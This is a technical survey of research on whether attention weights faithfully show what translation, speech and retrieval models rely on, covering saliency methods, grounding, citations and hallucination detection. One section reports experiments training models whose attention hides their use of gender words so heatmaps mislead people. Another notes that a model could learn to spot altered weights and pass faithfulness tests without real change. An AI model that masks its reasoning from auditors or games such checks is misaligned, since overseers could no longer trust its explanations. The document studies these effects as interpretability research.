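The BLEU scores are averages over three training runs. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the new term stops the decoder from relying too much on the prefix. In one example, the ordinary model translates "es ist alles hier" as "it's all right", a common English phrase, and keeps this translation when its attention weights are changed. The retrained model correctly translates it as "it's all here".

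Scores rose for every part of speech. In German–English, they rose from 13% to 63% for particles and from 47% to 80% for verbs, but only from 84% to 86% for numerals. Numbers are hard to guess from the prefix, so the decoder already depended on attention to get them right.

Attention in the retrained models was slightly more spread out than before. Moradi and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for spread-out attention, which halved the average spread in both language pairs but did not improve faithfulness. In Czech–English, the faithfulness score for content words fell from 78% to 73%. A decoder can therefore produce a heatmap that singles out one source word per output word without depending more on its attention weights.

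One weakness is that the training rewards models for passing the same tests used to evaluate them. A model could learn to recognise unnatural weights and change its output when they appear, without using the source more at other times. A general ability to detect altered weights could also explain why training on one kind of change carries over to the others. After training on shuffled weights alone, the share of German–English function words that changed under equal weights rose from 48% to 97%. The better translations are some evidence of real dependence on the source, but deleting source words would test this more directly.

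These results come from models with one attention head. Moradi and colleagues expect larger models to score worse, because a larger model's decoder is better at predicting the next word from the prefix. Researchers testing a Transformer would also have to decide how to combine heads that may differ in faithfulness.

### Weights trained to mislead

Training can also break the connection between attention weights and use. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set $I$ of input words that a model needs for its task and penalised attention to them:

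$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big) .$$

The penalty is $2.3\lambda$ if the chosen words receive 0.9 of the weight and $0.1\lambda$ if they receive 0.1. The model can reduce the penalty by using the words less, or by using them in a way that the weights don't show.

Pruthi and colleagues trained one classifier to decide from a biography whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician, using data selected so that gender was a useful clue. In a recurrent model, words such as "she" and "Mr." received 50.3% of the attention. The penalty reduced this to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the manipulated model was evidently still using them. People shown the manipulated heatmaps tended to believe the model ignored gender.

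The trick sometimes reduces accuracy. When the recurrent model had to judge a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence, removing almost all attention from the review lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

Pruthi and colleagues extended the method to encoder-decoder models, which earlier studies of this question had left out. Three of their tasks were artificial (copying a sequence of symbols, reversing it, or swapping each pair of neighbours), so the input symbol responsible for each output symbol was known exactly. The fourth was translating image captions from English into German, with fast-align supplying the word links. In each task they penalised attention to the input token that corresponds to the current output token, so the model had to produce the right output while attending somewhere else. They report that attention was surprisingly easy to manipulate across their classification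 and sequence tasks without much loss of performance.

The manipulated models still use the penalised words, through mechanisms that can also arise without a penalty. Recurrent connections carry information from a penalised word to its neighbours, which the model can attend to without penalty. When Pruthi and colleagues blocked this route, models tended to lengthen the vectors of the penalised words, so that a tiny attention weight still made a large contribution. Other workarounds varied with the random starting point.

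These experiments show that a model can translate well and rely heavily on a word while giving it a low attention weight. They do not show that the weights of an ordinary translation model mislead, because its training does not reward hiding which words it uses. The weights are therefore informative to an auditor only if the auditor also knows what the training rewarded.

The findings are compatible with the collapse Vashishth and colleagues saw when they changed weights only at test time. A trained decoder can depend heavily on its particular weights, even though another training run could have produced equally good output with very different weights.

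### Giving a student model the teacher's attributions

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* evaluates explanations by whether they help a second model translate. For each sentence pair, a trained teacher model provides a map that scores every combination of source and target word. The second model, the student, starts untrained and learns from 220,000 sentence pairs. It combines the map with its own attention scores before softmax. When tested, it receives the source sentence and the map and must produce the translation.

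The study compares eight ways of making the maps, including averaging the teacher's attention over layers and heads, and value zeroing. Value zeroing sets the value vector at one position to zero and measures how much the model's internal vector at another position changes. The table shows some of the student's German–English BLEU scores with maps from a Marian-MT teacher. Without a map, the student scored 25.8.

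| Source of the map | Multiplied into encoder self-attention | Multiplied into cross-attention | Replacing cross-attention scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 45.8 | 25.6 | 15.7 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.5 | 23.0 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 28.6 | 22.6 |

The largest gain for cross-attention was 4.7 points, in French–English with integrated gradients. In Arabic–English, replacing the cross-attention scores with the teacher's attention lowered BLEU from 40.7 to 13.7.

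The paper's main hypothesis for the poor cross-attention results is that the maps don't match the text the student writes, which confuses the student and prevents it from correcting itself. The teacher computes the maps from the correct translation, so each row belongs to a particular word of that translation, but the student writes its own text. If the correct translation is "We must act now" and the student begins with "Now", its second word is "we", but it receives the row for "must". Even a perfectly faithful map would have this mismatch, so the poor results are not evidence that the maps are unfaithful.

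The large gains in the encoder also need careful interpretation. In that setting, the whole map is available before the student generates anything, and it contains hints about the translation the student has to produce. A gain of 20 BLEU points measures how useful those hints are. The content of the maps does matter, since random maps lowered BLEU by 2.1 to 2.9 points across the three language pairs.

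A second version of the test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it scores the student on reproducing the teacher's own translations. Adding attention maps to the encoder raised German–English BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4. But a map can help the student by revealing the order and number of the target words, whether or not the teacher depended on the source words the map highlights.

In the same study, a small Transformer learned to reproduce the maps from sentence pairs. The better it recovered a method's three highest-scoring source words, the more that method helped the student, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97. The test may therefore favour maps that are easy for a Transformer to imitate. It can show that a map contains usable information about how two sentences correspond, but showing what the teacher used would require intervening on the teacher.

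### Finding a set of words that is enough

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, intervene on the words themselves. For each output word $y_t$, they look for a rationale, the smallest set $S$ of source and prefix words from which the model would still predict it:

$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{y}\, p(y \mid S) = y_t .$$

Checking every possible set of words would take too long, so the method builds one greedily. It starts with the word just before $y_t$, tries adding each remaining word and keeps the one that raises the probability of $y_t$ most. It stops as soon as $y_t$ is the model's top prediction. In one example with a language model, the word to explain is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13, while adding "loud" gives 0.41, so the method adds "loud" to the rationale.

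Incomplete sentences are unfamiliar input, which can badly distort a test. Vafa and colleagues show that when the language model GPT-2 is given only the word "the", anywhere but at the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". They solve the problem by training models further on texts with randomly missing words, which leaves the BLEU score of their German–English Transformer unchanged at 34.8. But the explanations then apply to the adjusted model, which may not use its input in quite the same way as the original.

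To test faithfulness, they joined 500 pairs of unrelated German sentences and their translations. The model had produced each translation from its own sentence alone, so a rationale for a word in one translation should contain nothing from the other sentence. They built comparison rationales by adding words in order of attention or gradients until the model predicted the right word. In a separate test on 500 sentence pairs with human word alignments, they checked whether the first source word each method chose matched the annotation.

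| Method | Words from the wrong source sentence, per rationale | Rationales with at least one such word | Source words per rationale, alignment test | First word matches annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers and heads | 0.58 | 8% | 10.7 | 66% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | 9% | 10.8 | 59% |
| Length of the gradient | 0.40 | 6% | 10.2 | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 23% | 11.3 | 42% |
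| Gradient times embedding | 6.25 | 42% | 13.2 | 40% |
| Greedy rationales | 0.12 | 9% | 4.9 | 64% |

Attention did better than the case for saliency methods would suggest. It included far fewer irrelevant words than integrated gradients or gradient times embedding, and only the gradient norm did slightly better. Replacing attention with a gradient method could therefore make an explanation much worse, depending on the method.

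Averaged attention was also the best at picking the first word. It was worse at ranking the later ones, and needed more than twice as many source words as the greedy method before the model could make its prediction. If the second word the model needs is tenth in the attention ranking, the rationale has to include the eight words in between. This fits the results of Moradi and colleagues, in which the top position carried most of the information for content words.

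Part of the greedy method's advantage comes from choosing words by the same criterion that ends the search. The distractor test also assumes that the model ignores the unrelated sentence. If that sentence did influence a prediction, the test would penalize a method for correctly pointing to it.

The words in a rationale are enough for a prediction, but they may not be the words the model used when it had the full input. If a source sentence names Paris twice, either mention may be enough for the decoder to write "Paris". The greedy method would stop after finding one mention, and deleting that mention from the full sentence might not change the prediction.

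## Attention compared with measured relevance in speech models

A speech recording has no separate words to delete, so researchers mask small regions of the sound and measure how the prediction changes. Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with these measurements in models that transcribe and translate speech. They conclude that attention captures only about half of the input's relevance, but they get that figure by reading correlations as percentages.

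### How SPES measures relevance

Speech models usually take in sound as a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, present a method for finding the parts of this grid that matter for a given output token:

1. SPES groups neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, at three levels of detail from 400 to 600 patches per second of sound.
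2. It masks about half of the patches at random by setting them to zero, which is the recording's average energy.
3. The model predicts the token again from the masked recording and the unchanged target prefix.
4. SPES measures how far the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary have moved, using the KL divergence.

It repeats the last three steps 20,000 times. The score of each cell is the average divergence over the runs that masked it:

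$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k\,(1 - M_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - M_k)}, \qquad r_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)\,\|\,P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X^{(k)})\big).$$

Here $X$ is the spectrogram, $X^{(k)}$ is its masked version in run $k$, and $M_k$ is 0 for masked cells and 1 for the rest.

Suppose a recording has only two patches. Masking patch A gives a divergence of 2.0, masking B gives 0.1, and masking both gives 2.2. Over many runs, the divergence averages 2.1 when A is masked and 1.15 when B is masked. B's score is high, although B hardly matters, because half of the runs that mask B also mask A. Only the differences between scores are therefore informative. SPES rescales the scores afterwards.

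The masked recordings are not unfamiliar input for these models, because their training also set parts of the spectrogram to zero.

The maps can show which frequencies matter as well as which moments. For the word "so", the scores were high at frequencies above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of an "s" has its energy. For "no", they peaked near 300 Hz, as expected for an "n". Cross-attention can't distinguish frequencies because it has only one weight for each moment.

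### Scoring a map by deletion

Fucci and colleagues test a map's faithfulness with a deletion score. They set the highest-ranked cells of each spectrogram to zero, 5% at a time, and record the word error rate, capped at 100%, after each step. The score is the area under the curve. For an error rate that starts at 10%, the score would be about 98 if the rate jumped to 100% after the first step and stayed there, and 55 if it rose to 100% in a straight line.

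On English talks, SPES scored 92.5. A version that masked single cells instead of patches scored 71.4, and an older method that covers most of the sound with noise scored 65.0. For translation, the curve plots BLEU, so lower is better. SPES scored 2.3 for English–German, and the other two methods scored 8.8 and 10.9, respectively. SPES has some advantage in this test because it ranks cells by the effect of setting them to zero, which is also how the test removes them.

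### Comparing attention with two maps

Papi and colleagues trained their own three models to be sure the test recordings were not in the training data. The smallest has 125 million parameters and only transcribes English. The other two, with 474 and 878 million, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The test recordings were about three hours of English and six hours of Italian speech from the European Parliament.

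Each encoder position in these models covers 40 milliseconds. To match this resolution, Papi and colleagues reduced each SPES map to one number per position, the highest score at any frequency within those 40 milliseconds. They then computed the Pearson correlation between attention weights and saliency over all output tokens and positions of a recording, and averaged the correlations over recordings.

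A second map measures the relevance of the encoder's output vectors instead of the sound. The procedure is the same, except that it sets whole encoder vectors to zero, each with a probability of 0.7. The decoder's attention weights apply to these vectors, so if context mixing in the encoder explains part of the mismatch between attention and the first map, attention should match the second map better.

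The comparison matters in practice because attention weights take much less time to obtain than saliency maps. For the smallest model, transcribing the test set and collecting the attention weights took about 2.5 minutes, while computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours. For the largest model, computing the maps took six to eight days, depending on the language.

### Heads, layers and averages

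Single heads matched input saliency poorly. In the 125-million-parameter model, their correlations with it ranged from −0.02 to 0.52, and no head in the first two layers exceeded 0.17. Averaging attention across the heads in each layer gave correlations of 0.11 and 0.18 for the first two layers, 0.44 for the third, and 0.55 to 0.59 for the last three. In every layer but the third, the averaged attention correlated more strongly with saliency than any single head did. Averaging over all layers and heads gave 0.58.

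Averaging may help because saliency measures everything the model takes from a stretch of sound, whichever head it passes through. Papi and colleagues suggest that averaging over more heads and layers could also improve tools for timing words. But in Whisper, Yeh and colleagues located word endings far better with ten selected heads than with all 384. A head that follows the speaker closely is useful for timing, even if the model also needs context from other heads.

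The table gives the correlations for attention averaged over all layers and heads:

| Task | Parameters | Input saliency | Encoder-output saliency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English recognition | 125M | 0.577 | 0.752 | 0.175 |
| English recognition | 474M | 0.633 | 0.706 | 0.073 |
| English recognition | 878M | 0.621 | 0.718 | 0.097 |
| Italian recognition | 474M | 0.539 | 0.594 | 0.055 |
| Italian recognition | 878M | 0.544 | 0.573 | 0.029 |
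| English-to-Italian translation | 474M | 0.549 | 0.659 | 0.110 |
| English-to-Italian translation | 878M | 0.551 | 0.683 | 0.132 |
| Italian-to-English translation | 474M | 0.485 | 0.519 | 0.034 |
| Italian-to-English translation | 878M | 0.492 | 0.633 | 0.141 |

Model size made almost no difference to how well cross-attention matched input saliency. Between the two larger models, the correlation fell by 0.012 for English recognition and rose by 0.002 to 0.007 in the other three settings. With only one trained model of each size, differences this small could come from chance in training. Task and language mattered much more, as both models had correlations at least 0.12 higher for English recognition than for Italian-to-English translation. Papi and colleagues attribute this gap to translation being harder and to English making up 84% of the training data.

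The match with encoder-output saliency varied more with model size, but two of the values look swapped. When the 878-million-parameter model translates from Italian, the average is 0.633, well above the best single layer (0.553). When it transcribes Italian, the average is 0.573, well below the best layer (0.619). Swapping the two averages would put both slightly above the best layer, like this model's other averages.

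### What the gap says about context mixing

In all nine rows, attention correlated more strongly with the encoder's output than with the sound itself. Papi and colleagues treat the gap between the two correlations as a measure of context mixing and put its influence at 6.6% to 16.7%. These percentages are the gap divided by the encoder-output correlation. The range fits only the 474-million-parameter model, and the published correlations for all three models give 5% to 23%.

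The gap doesn't isolate context mixing, because the two maps also use different masks and the input map has to be reduced to one score per position. In preliminary tests on the smallest model, averaging the SPES scores within each 40-millisecond window instead of taking the highest lowered the correlation with input saliency from 0.57 to 0.46. Masking 10% of the encoder vectors instead of 70% lowered the other correlation from 0.75 to 0.54. Papi and colleagues reasonably chose the settings with the best deletion scores, but both drops are larger than most of the gaps in the table.

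The second map also includes some effects of redistributed attention, because setting an encoder vector to zero changes its key. The gap is consistently in the same direction, which is good evidence that context mixing weakens the link between attention and sound, but the size of the gap is a rough estimate at best.

### A correlation of 0.6 is not 60% of relevance

Papi and colleagues write that attention accounts for 49% to 63% of input relevance and 52% to 75% of encoder-output relevance. These percentages are correlations multiplied by 100. The share of variance that a straight-line fit explains is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 36% of the variance. For the two larger models, attention explains 24% to 40% of the variance in input relevance.

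Shared variance also doesn't measure how much of the relevant sound receives attention, and neither does the correlation it is computed from. Suppose a recording has ten positions, three equally relevant to a word and seven irrelevant. If attention puts all its weight on one of the three relevant positions, the correlation is 0.51, even though none of the weight falls on irrelevant sound. If attention spreads evenly over five positions that include all three, the correlation is 0.65, even though two fifths of the weight falls on irrelevant sound.

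The saliency maps measure only the effect of the sound and hold fixed the prefix, which is the text the model has already written. Even a perfect correlation with attention would therefore leave out what the model took from the prefix. SPES can produce a separate map for the prefix, and Fucci and colleagues found that the prefix matters especially for some tokens. Punctuation marks, the end-of-sentence token and "years" had scattered spectrogram maps, which suggests that little in the sound determined these tokens. The model often predicted "years" from a number it had just written.

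Papi and colleagues also corrected the attention weights used in the comparison. To suppress attention sinks, they normalised the weights at each position by their mean and variance. If a sink receives weights of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.78 for three output tokens, normalisation turns them into 0, 1.22 and −1.22. This removes the constant high weight, but a fluctuation of 0.02 now looks as large as a real peak elsewhere. The published correlations therefore do not describe the raw heatmap that users normally see.

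The SPES maps also contain errors, which Papi and colleagues acknowledge by calling SPES a "silver reference". Random error in the maps would lower every correlation with attention. For example, if two independent SPES runs correlated at 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.6 would correspond to about 0.67 with an error-free map. Systematic errors could raise or lower the correlations.

### What deletion adds

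Deletion scores avoid some of these problems because they test attention against the model's output rather than against another map. For the 125-million-parameter model, attention scored 41.2. The SPES map scored 52.9 when reduced to the same resolution and 91.3 at full resolution.

At equal resolution, saliency scored 11.7 points higher than attention at finding damaging positions. The much larger increase to 91.3 comes partly from adding frequency, which attention could not represent even if it picked out exactly the right moments, and partly from a difference in what the test removes. Deleting a fifth of the cells can remove the most informative frequencies from every word, whereas deleting a fifth of the positions leaves the rest of the recording intact. The map used for the correlations was the one that scored 52.9.

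The test ranks positions for a whole sentence, so it does not check whether attention links each word to the right sound. Attention that matched every word with its neighbour's sound could get the same score, as long as the sentence totals stayed the same.

A less detailed saliency method may do no better than attention. *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of Whisper's large version on audiobooks. On its deletion measure, where lower is better, raw attention scored 0.58 and occlusion, which masks whole stretches of time, scored 0.60. SHAP, which estimates each part's average effect over many combinations, scored 0.68, and LIME scored 0.72. The difference between attention and occlusion is smaller than the variation between runs, which the researchers estimate at 0.03 to 0.07.

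Their own method scored 0.45. It gives more influence to heads with concentrated attention, multiplies the weights by gradients and checks each layer by disabling its cross-attention. Without the emphasis on concentrated heads, the score was 0.57. Attention can therefore be a useful part of an explanation, but the better score also depends on gradients and interventions, which raw weights do not include.

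### Relevance to which question

Standard saliency maps show which sounds affected the prediction of a word, but someone may want to know why the model chose that word over a particular alternative. English "I am curious" has two Italian translations, with "curiosa" for a woman and "curioso" for a man. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, adapted SPES to explain such choices. For a chosen word $t$ and an alternative $f$, they score a mask by

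$$\frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(f)} - \frac{\tilde p(t)}{\tilde p(t)+\tilde p(f)},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the probability after masking. Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 0.6 and "curioso" 0.2. A mask that reduces them to 0.06 and 0.02 scores zero, because it makes the word unlikely without affecting the choice of gender. A mask that changes both to 0.3 scores 0.25.

For English-to-French translation, these maps had a correlation of only 0.33 with standard saliency maps. When the model still produced either a feminine or a masculine form, removing the top 5% of the sound they highlighted changed over 70% of feminine forms to masculine. Since the attention weights are the same whichever ending the decoder chooses, even an attention map that matched SPES perfectly could miss the sounds that determined the gender.

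### Knowing when to wait

Despite these limits, attention works well in simultaneous translation, where a system has to translate while someone is still speaking. If it writes too early, it has to guess, and if it waits too long, the translation lags behind. Papi, Negri and Turchi (2023), in *Attention as a Guide for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, use cross-attention to decide. Their rule, EDAtt, allows the model to write its next token $i$ if

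$$\sum_{j=n-\lambda+1}^{n} \bar\alpha_{ij} < \theta ,$$

where $n$ is the number of encoder positions so far, $\lambda$ is the number of recent positions to check and $\theta$ is a threshold. With $\lambda = 2$ and a threshold of 0.2, a token that puts 0.05 of its weight on the last two positions goes out, while one that puts 0.4 there has to wait for more sound.

The raw weights were unsuitable because they were concentrated on the last position, regardless of the recording's length. After the researchers removed that position and rescaled the rest, the weights moved through the audio roughly in step with the translation. Averaging the heads of the fourth of six decoder layers gave good results. Averaging over all layers made the translations worse, although it gave nearly the best match with saliency in the later study.

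EDAtt needed no special training for simultaneous use. With computing time included in the delay, it beat a system built for simultaneous translation by up to 7 BLEU points for German and 4 for Spanish.

*AlignAtt* (Papi, Turchi and Negri, 2023) uses a simpler rule than EDAtt. The system checks only the audio position with the highest attention weight and stops writing when that position is among the last few received. In the paper's example, the system has received the start of an English sentence and written "Ich werde heute". The next candidate, "darüber", attends mostly to the newest audio, so the system waits. After receiving more audio, it drops "darüber" and continues with "über Klima sprechen". Across eight target languages, AlignAtt scored up to 2 BLEU points higher than EDAtt and came within 1 point, on average, of translating with the full recording available.

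These rules need much less from attention than an explanation does. They only check whether the peak lies in the newest sound, so an error of half a second in the middle of a long recording changes nothing. A needless wait adds a short delay, and the system can try again when more sound arrives. Developers can also adjust how many recent positions the rules check to balance speed and quality. The rules would work even if the model did not use the sound under the peak, provided that the peak moved with the part of the speech being translated.

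*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) applied the rule to a decoder-only language model that translates a live transcript. It used eight self-attention heads per language pair, selected for their agreement with word alignments. In a diagnostic test, an average of 17% of the attention from the model's proposed words went to the source text and 81% to other parts of the prompt, including the translation so far. At a delay of about two seconds, the system scored 28.8 BLEU for English-to-German, compared with 22.4 for the competition's baseline, but it fell below the baseline for Chinese. The rule used only the position of the attention peak within the source text, so it could decide when to wait without accounting for attention to the rest of the prompt.

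## What it takes for an output to be grounded in a source

A citation has to meet a higher standard than a rule for when a simultaneous translator should wait. Someone who reads "The tower was completed in 1889 [1]" will assume that the first passage says so and that the system took the date from it. Grounding requires both: the source has to support the output, and the output has to depend on the source. (In research on images, the word often has a narrower meaning, the linking of phrases to objects in a picture, which Ilinykh and Dobnik (2022), in *Attention as Grounding*, observed in cross-attention.)

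### Support and dependence

A source supports an output if someone who accepts the source should also accept the output. Support is a relation between two texts, so a person or a program can check it without access to the model. Dependence concerns the model. An output depends on a source if changing only the source would change the output, or at least its probability. One way to measure this is

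$$D = \log \frac{P(y \mid x, s)}{P(y \mid x, s')},$$

where $y$ is the output, $s$ the source, $s'$ an altered source or none at all, and $x$ the rest of the input.

Each condition can hold without the other. In the Eiffel Tower example, a date the model recalls from training can match the passage without depending on it. If the model instead misreads the date in the passage, its output depends on the passage, but the passage doesn't support it.

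### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) applies this distinction to systems that retrieve documents and cite them. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the document was among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. Most evaluations check only correctness, and some call it faithfulness.

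In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a system answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. Citing the second is incorrect because it mentions Berlin without saying that it is the capital. Citing the first is correct, but it is unfaithful if the system already had the answer and then looked for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and a reader cannot tell it from faithful citation by looking at the output.

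One study tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter decoder-only model, using questions that people had typed into a search engine. The researchers took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each to another document, and ran the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

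Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, but this overstates the result, because 57% is the rate only for documents altered to attract a citation. The document that originally supported the phrase was normally still in the prompt, so an answer could depend on it and cite the altered one as well. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough to attract a citation. Testing whether the statement itself came from a document or from the model's memory would require changing the facts in the documents.

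### Four hard cases

Suppose the model learned in training that the tower dates from 1889, and the passage gives the same date. The probability of "1889" is 0.95 with the passage and 0.90 without it, so $D$ is only 0.05. But if someone changes the date in the passage to 1899 and the probability of "1889" falls to 0.10, $D$ is 2.25. The answer depends strongly on the date in the passage even though removing the whole passage hardly affects it. A claim that an output depends on a source therefore has to specify the change to the source. Attention could peak on "1889" in the passage whether the model copies the date or merely locates a date it would have written anyway.

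A model can also produce a correct citation number out of habit. If the supporting passage came first in most training examples, the model may learn to write "[1]" after every fact. When the first passage happens to be the right one and the date did come from it, the citation meets Wallat and colleagues' definition, which concerns only the statement. But readers also use the number to identify the passage the system used, so the number should depend on which passage that was. If the passage were moved to third place, a model with this habit would still write "[1]". Attention at the date does not reveal the habit, because the model chooses the number at a later step. An alignment score averaged over a 12-token answer hardly reflects that step, since it is only one of the twelve.

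In another case, the model attends to a passage and contradicts it. The passage says "The lifts were not ready on opening day", and the model writes that they were. The heatmap may still align "lifts" with "lifts" and "ready" with "ready". Deleting the passage would probably change the answer, since without it the model would be unlikely to mention lifts. Only comparing the two texts shows that the passage doesn't support the answer.

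Finally, two passages may say the same thing. Deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so removing one passage at a time makes the answer seem to depend on neither. Deleting both would show that it depends on the pair. An attention head may put its weight on one passage or divide it between them. If it divides a weight of 0.6 equally, the cited passage gets 0.3, half of what it would have received alone, although the answer now has more support.

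### Attention that trains a retriever

Some of the best evidence that cross-attention carries information about grounding comes from question answering. Fusion-in-Decoder is an encoder-decoder design that reads up to 100 retrieved passages. Its encoder processes each passage separately, paired with the question, and its decoder attends to all of them at once. The vectors for one passage therefore contain nothing from the others. Ordinary encoders mix information between passages, which makes it harder to tell which passage an alignment score reflects.

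Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, scored each passage by averaging the first output token's pre-softmax attention scores over all layers, heads and tokens in the passage. The model answered 48.2% of questions correctly with all 100 passages and 42.9% with only the ten that the retriever had ranked highest. With the ten that scored highest on attention, it answered 46.8% correctly, recovering almost three quarters of the loss.

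They then used the attention scores to train the retriever, a separate network that searches Wikipedia, so nobody had to label relevant passages. After each round, the new retriever fetched passages for training a new reader. When the first passages came from keyword search, the share of questions with the answer in the top 20 passages rose from 59.3% to 80.4% in two rounds. When they came from a language model with no training in retrieval, it rose from 4.8% to 67.8% in three. With the larger reader and a better initial retriever, the share of correct answers rose from 51.4% to 54.4% on the same benchmark, Natural Questions, and from 67.6% to 72.5% on TriviaQA.

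These gains would be hard to explain if attention were unrelated to how useful a passage is. But they show a connection only across many questions, and a passage can be useful without supporting the answer. Izacard and Grave give the example of the question "Where was Ada Lovelace born?" A passage saying that she died in London contains the right answer, London, but does not support it. A reader that took its answer from this passage would still be scored as correct, and so would a retriever that found it.

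In the same study, using all output tokens instead of only the first lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 45.8% in a simplified set-up. Taking the strongest head instead of averaging the heads made no difference. These choices matter much less for ranking whole passages than for word timing, probably because ranking needs less precision.

Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, correct the score for the length of the value vectors. Their retrieval-augmented model uses

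$$\alpha_n \lVert v_n \rVert_2$$

as the relevance of token $n$. They report slightly stronger results than with the earlier score. The correction leaves out the output matrix, which Kobayashi and colleagues included in their measure. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) uses the same product of weight and length in decoder-only readers, with self-attention in place of cross-attention.

*Atlas* also describes a way to train the retriever that tests dependence directly. It removes each passage $d_k$ from the retrieved set $\mathcal{D}$ in turn and gives it a share that grows as the answer $a$ to question $q$ becomes less likely:

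$$p(d_k) = \frac{1 / P(a \mid \mathcal{D} \setminus d_k, q)}{\sum_i 1 / P(a \mid \mathcal{D} \setminus d_i, q)} .$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 with a supporting passage and 0.1 without one. If only one of three passages supports the answer, leave-one-out scoring gives that passage 0.82 of the total score. If two passages both contain the fact, all three get one third, so the duplicates score no higher than the irrelevant passage. Another method in *Atlas* gives the model one passage at a time. This credits both duplicates, but it tests the model under different conditions from those in which it answers, when it has the whole set. Attention scores avoid both problems, but they don't measure how much the answer depends on each passage.

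### Tracking which facts a text mentions

Attention can also show which parts of an input have reached the output. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, studied T5 and BART models that turn a list of facts, called slots, into a sentence. Given a video game's name, rating and platforms, for instance, the model should mention all three. They found three patterns in the cross-attention:

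- In the first decoder layer, a weight above 0.9 marks the input token that the decoder has just copied.
- In the lower half of the layers, a high average weight marks a slot that the decoder is about to paraphrase, as when "poor" becomes "distasteful".
- When the decoder is about to stop, weight on a slot suggests that the text has left it out.

The last pattern corrects the second, because the decoder often attends to a slot and then does not mention it. In one sentence, the decoder attended to "Xbox" at two points where it could have named the platform and again at the end, but the word never appeared. A high weight can thus reflect a possible continuation that the decoder did not generate.

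Their method generates ten candidate sentences, uses these patterns to count missing or wrong slots and picks the candidate with the fewest. The table shows the share of slots with errors for the small version of T5:

| Data | Ordinary search | Selection by attention | Selection by hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO (video games) | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| E2E (restaurants) | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
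| MultiWOZ (several domains) | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |

Juraska and Walker set the thresholds on ViGGO alone, so the other two rows show that the patterns carry over to new material. The rules took dozens of hours to write and need extending for every new domain.

Juraska and Walker's method fails most often when the model attends to a fact and then contradicts it. In one example, the model wrote that a game with a Linux version was not available on Steam, Linux or Mac, and the method found no error. For yes-or-no slots, the attention weight tends to fall on the slot's name rather than its value. Juraska and Walker also exclude invented content, which may have no corresponding input. Grounding requires the input to support the output, but their method checks whether the output covers the input, so it would pass a sentence that mentioned every slot and added a false claim.

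### Translations detached from their source

A translation model occasionally ignores the source altogether. One turned a German sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view into "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for such cases in the attention weights of the last decoder layer. They averaged the weights over heads and output tokens, which gives each source token $j$ a share $\pi_j$, and measured the distance from equal shares:

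$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big| \pi_j - \tfrac{1}{n} \Big| .$$

If a five-token sentence has 0.8 of the weight on its end-of-sentence token and 0.05 on each of the others, the distance from uniform weights is 0.6. A second detector compares the weights with those of good translations by the same model, and a third combines the first two.

The test set has 3,415 German–English translations labeled by professional translators. Earlier detectors had flagged most of them as suspicious. In the table, a score of 100 means that a detector ranks every hallucination above every other translation, and 50 is chance. ALTI+ ranks translations by how little the source contributed to them. LaBSE is a separate model that compares the meaning of the source sentence with that of its translation.

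| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, distance from equal shares | 80.4 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Attention, distance from good translations | 84.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| Attention, combined | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Contributions (ALTI+) | 84.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| Probability of the translation | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
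| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Attention detects hallucinations well when the whole translation is unrelated to the source, although the model's own probability for the translation works nearly as well. Attention works much less well when only part of the translation is hallucinated. To catch 90% of all hallucinations, the combined detector also has to flag 48% of the translations that contain none.

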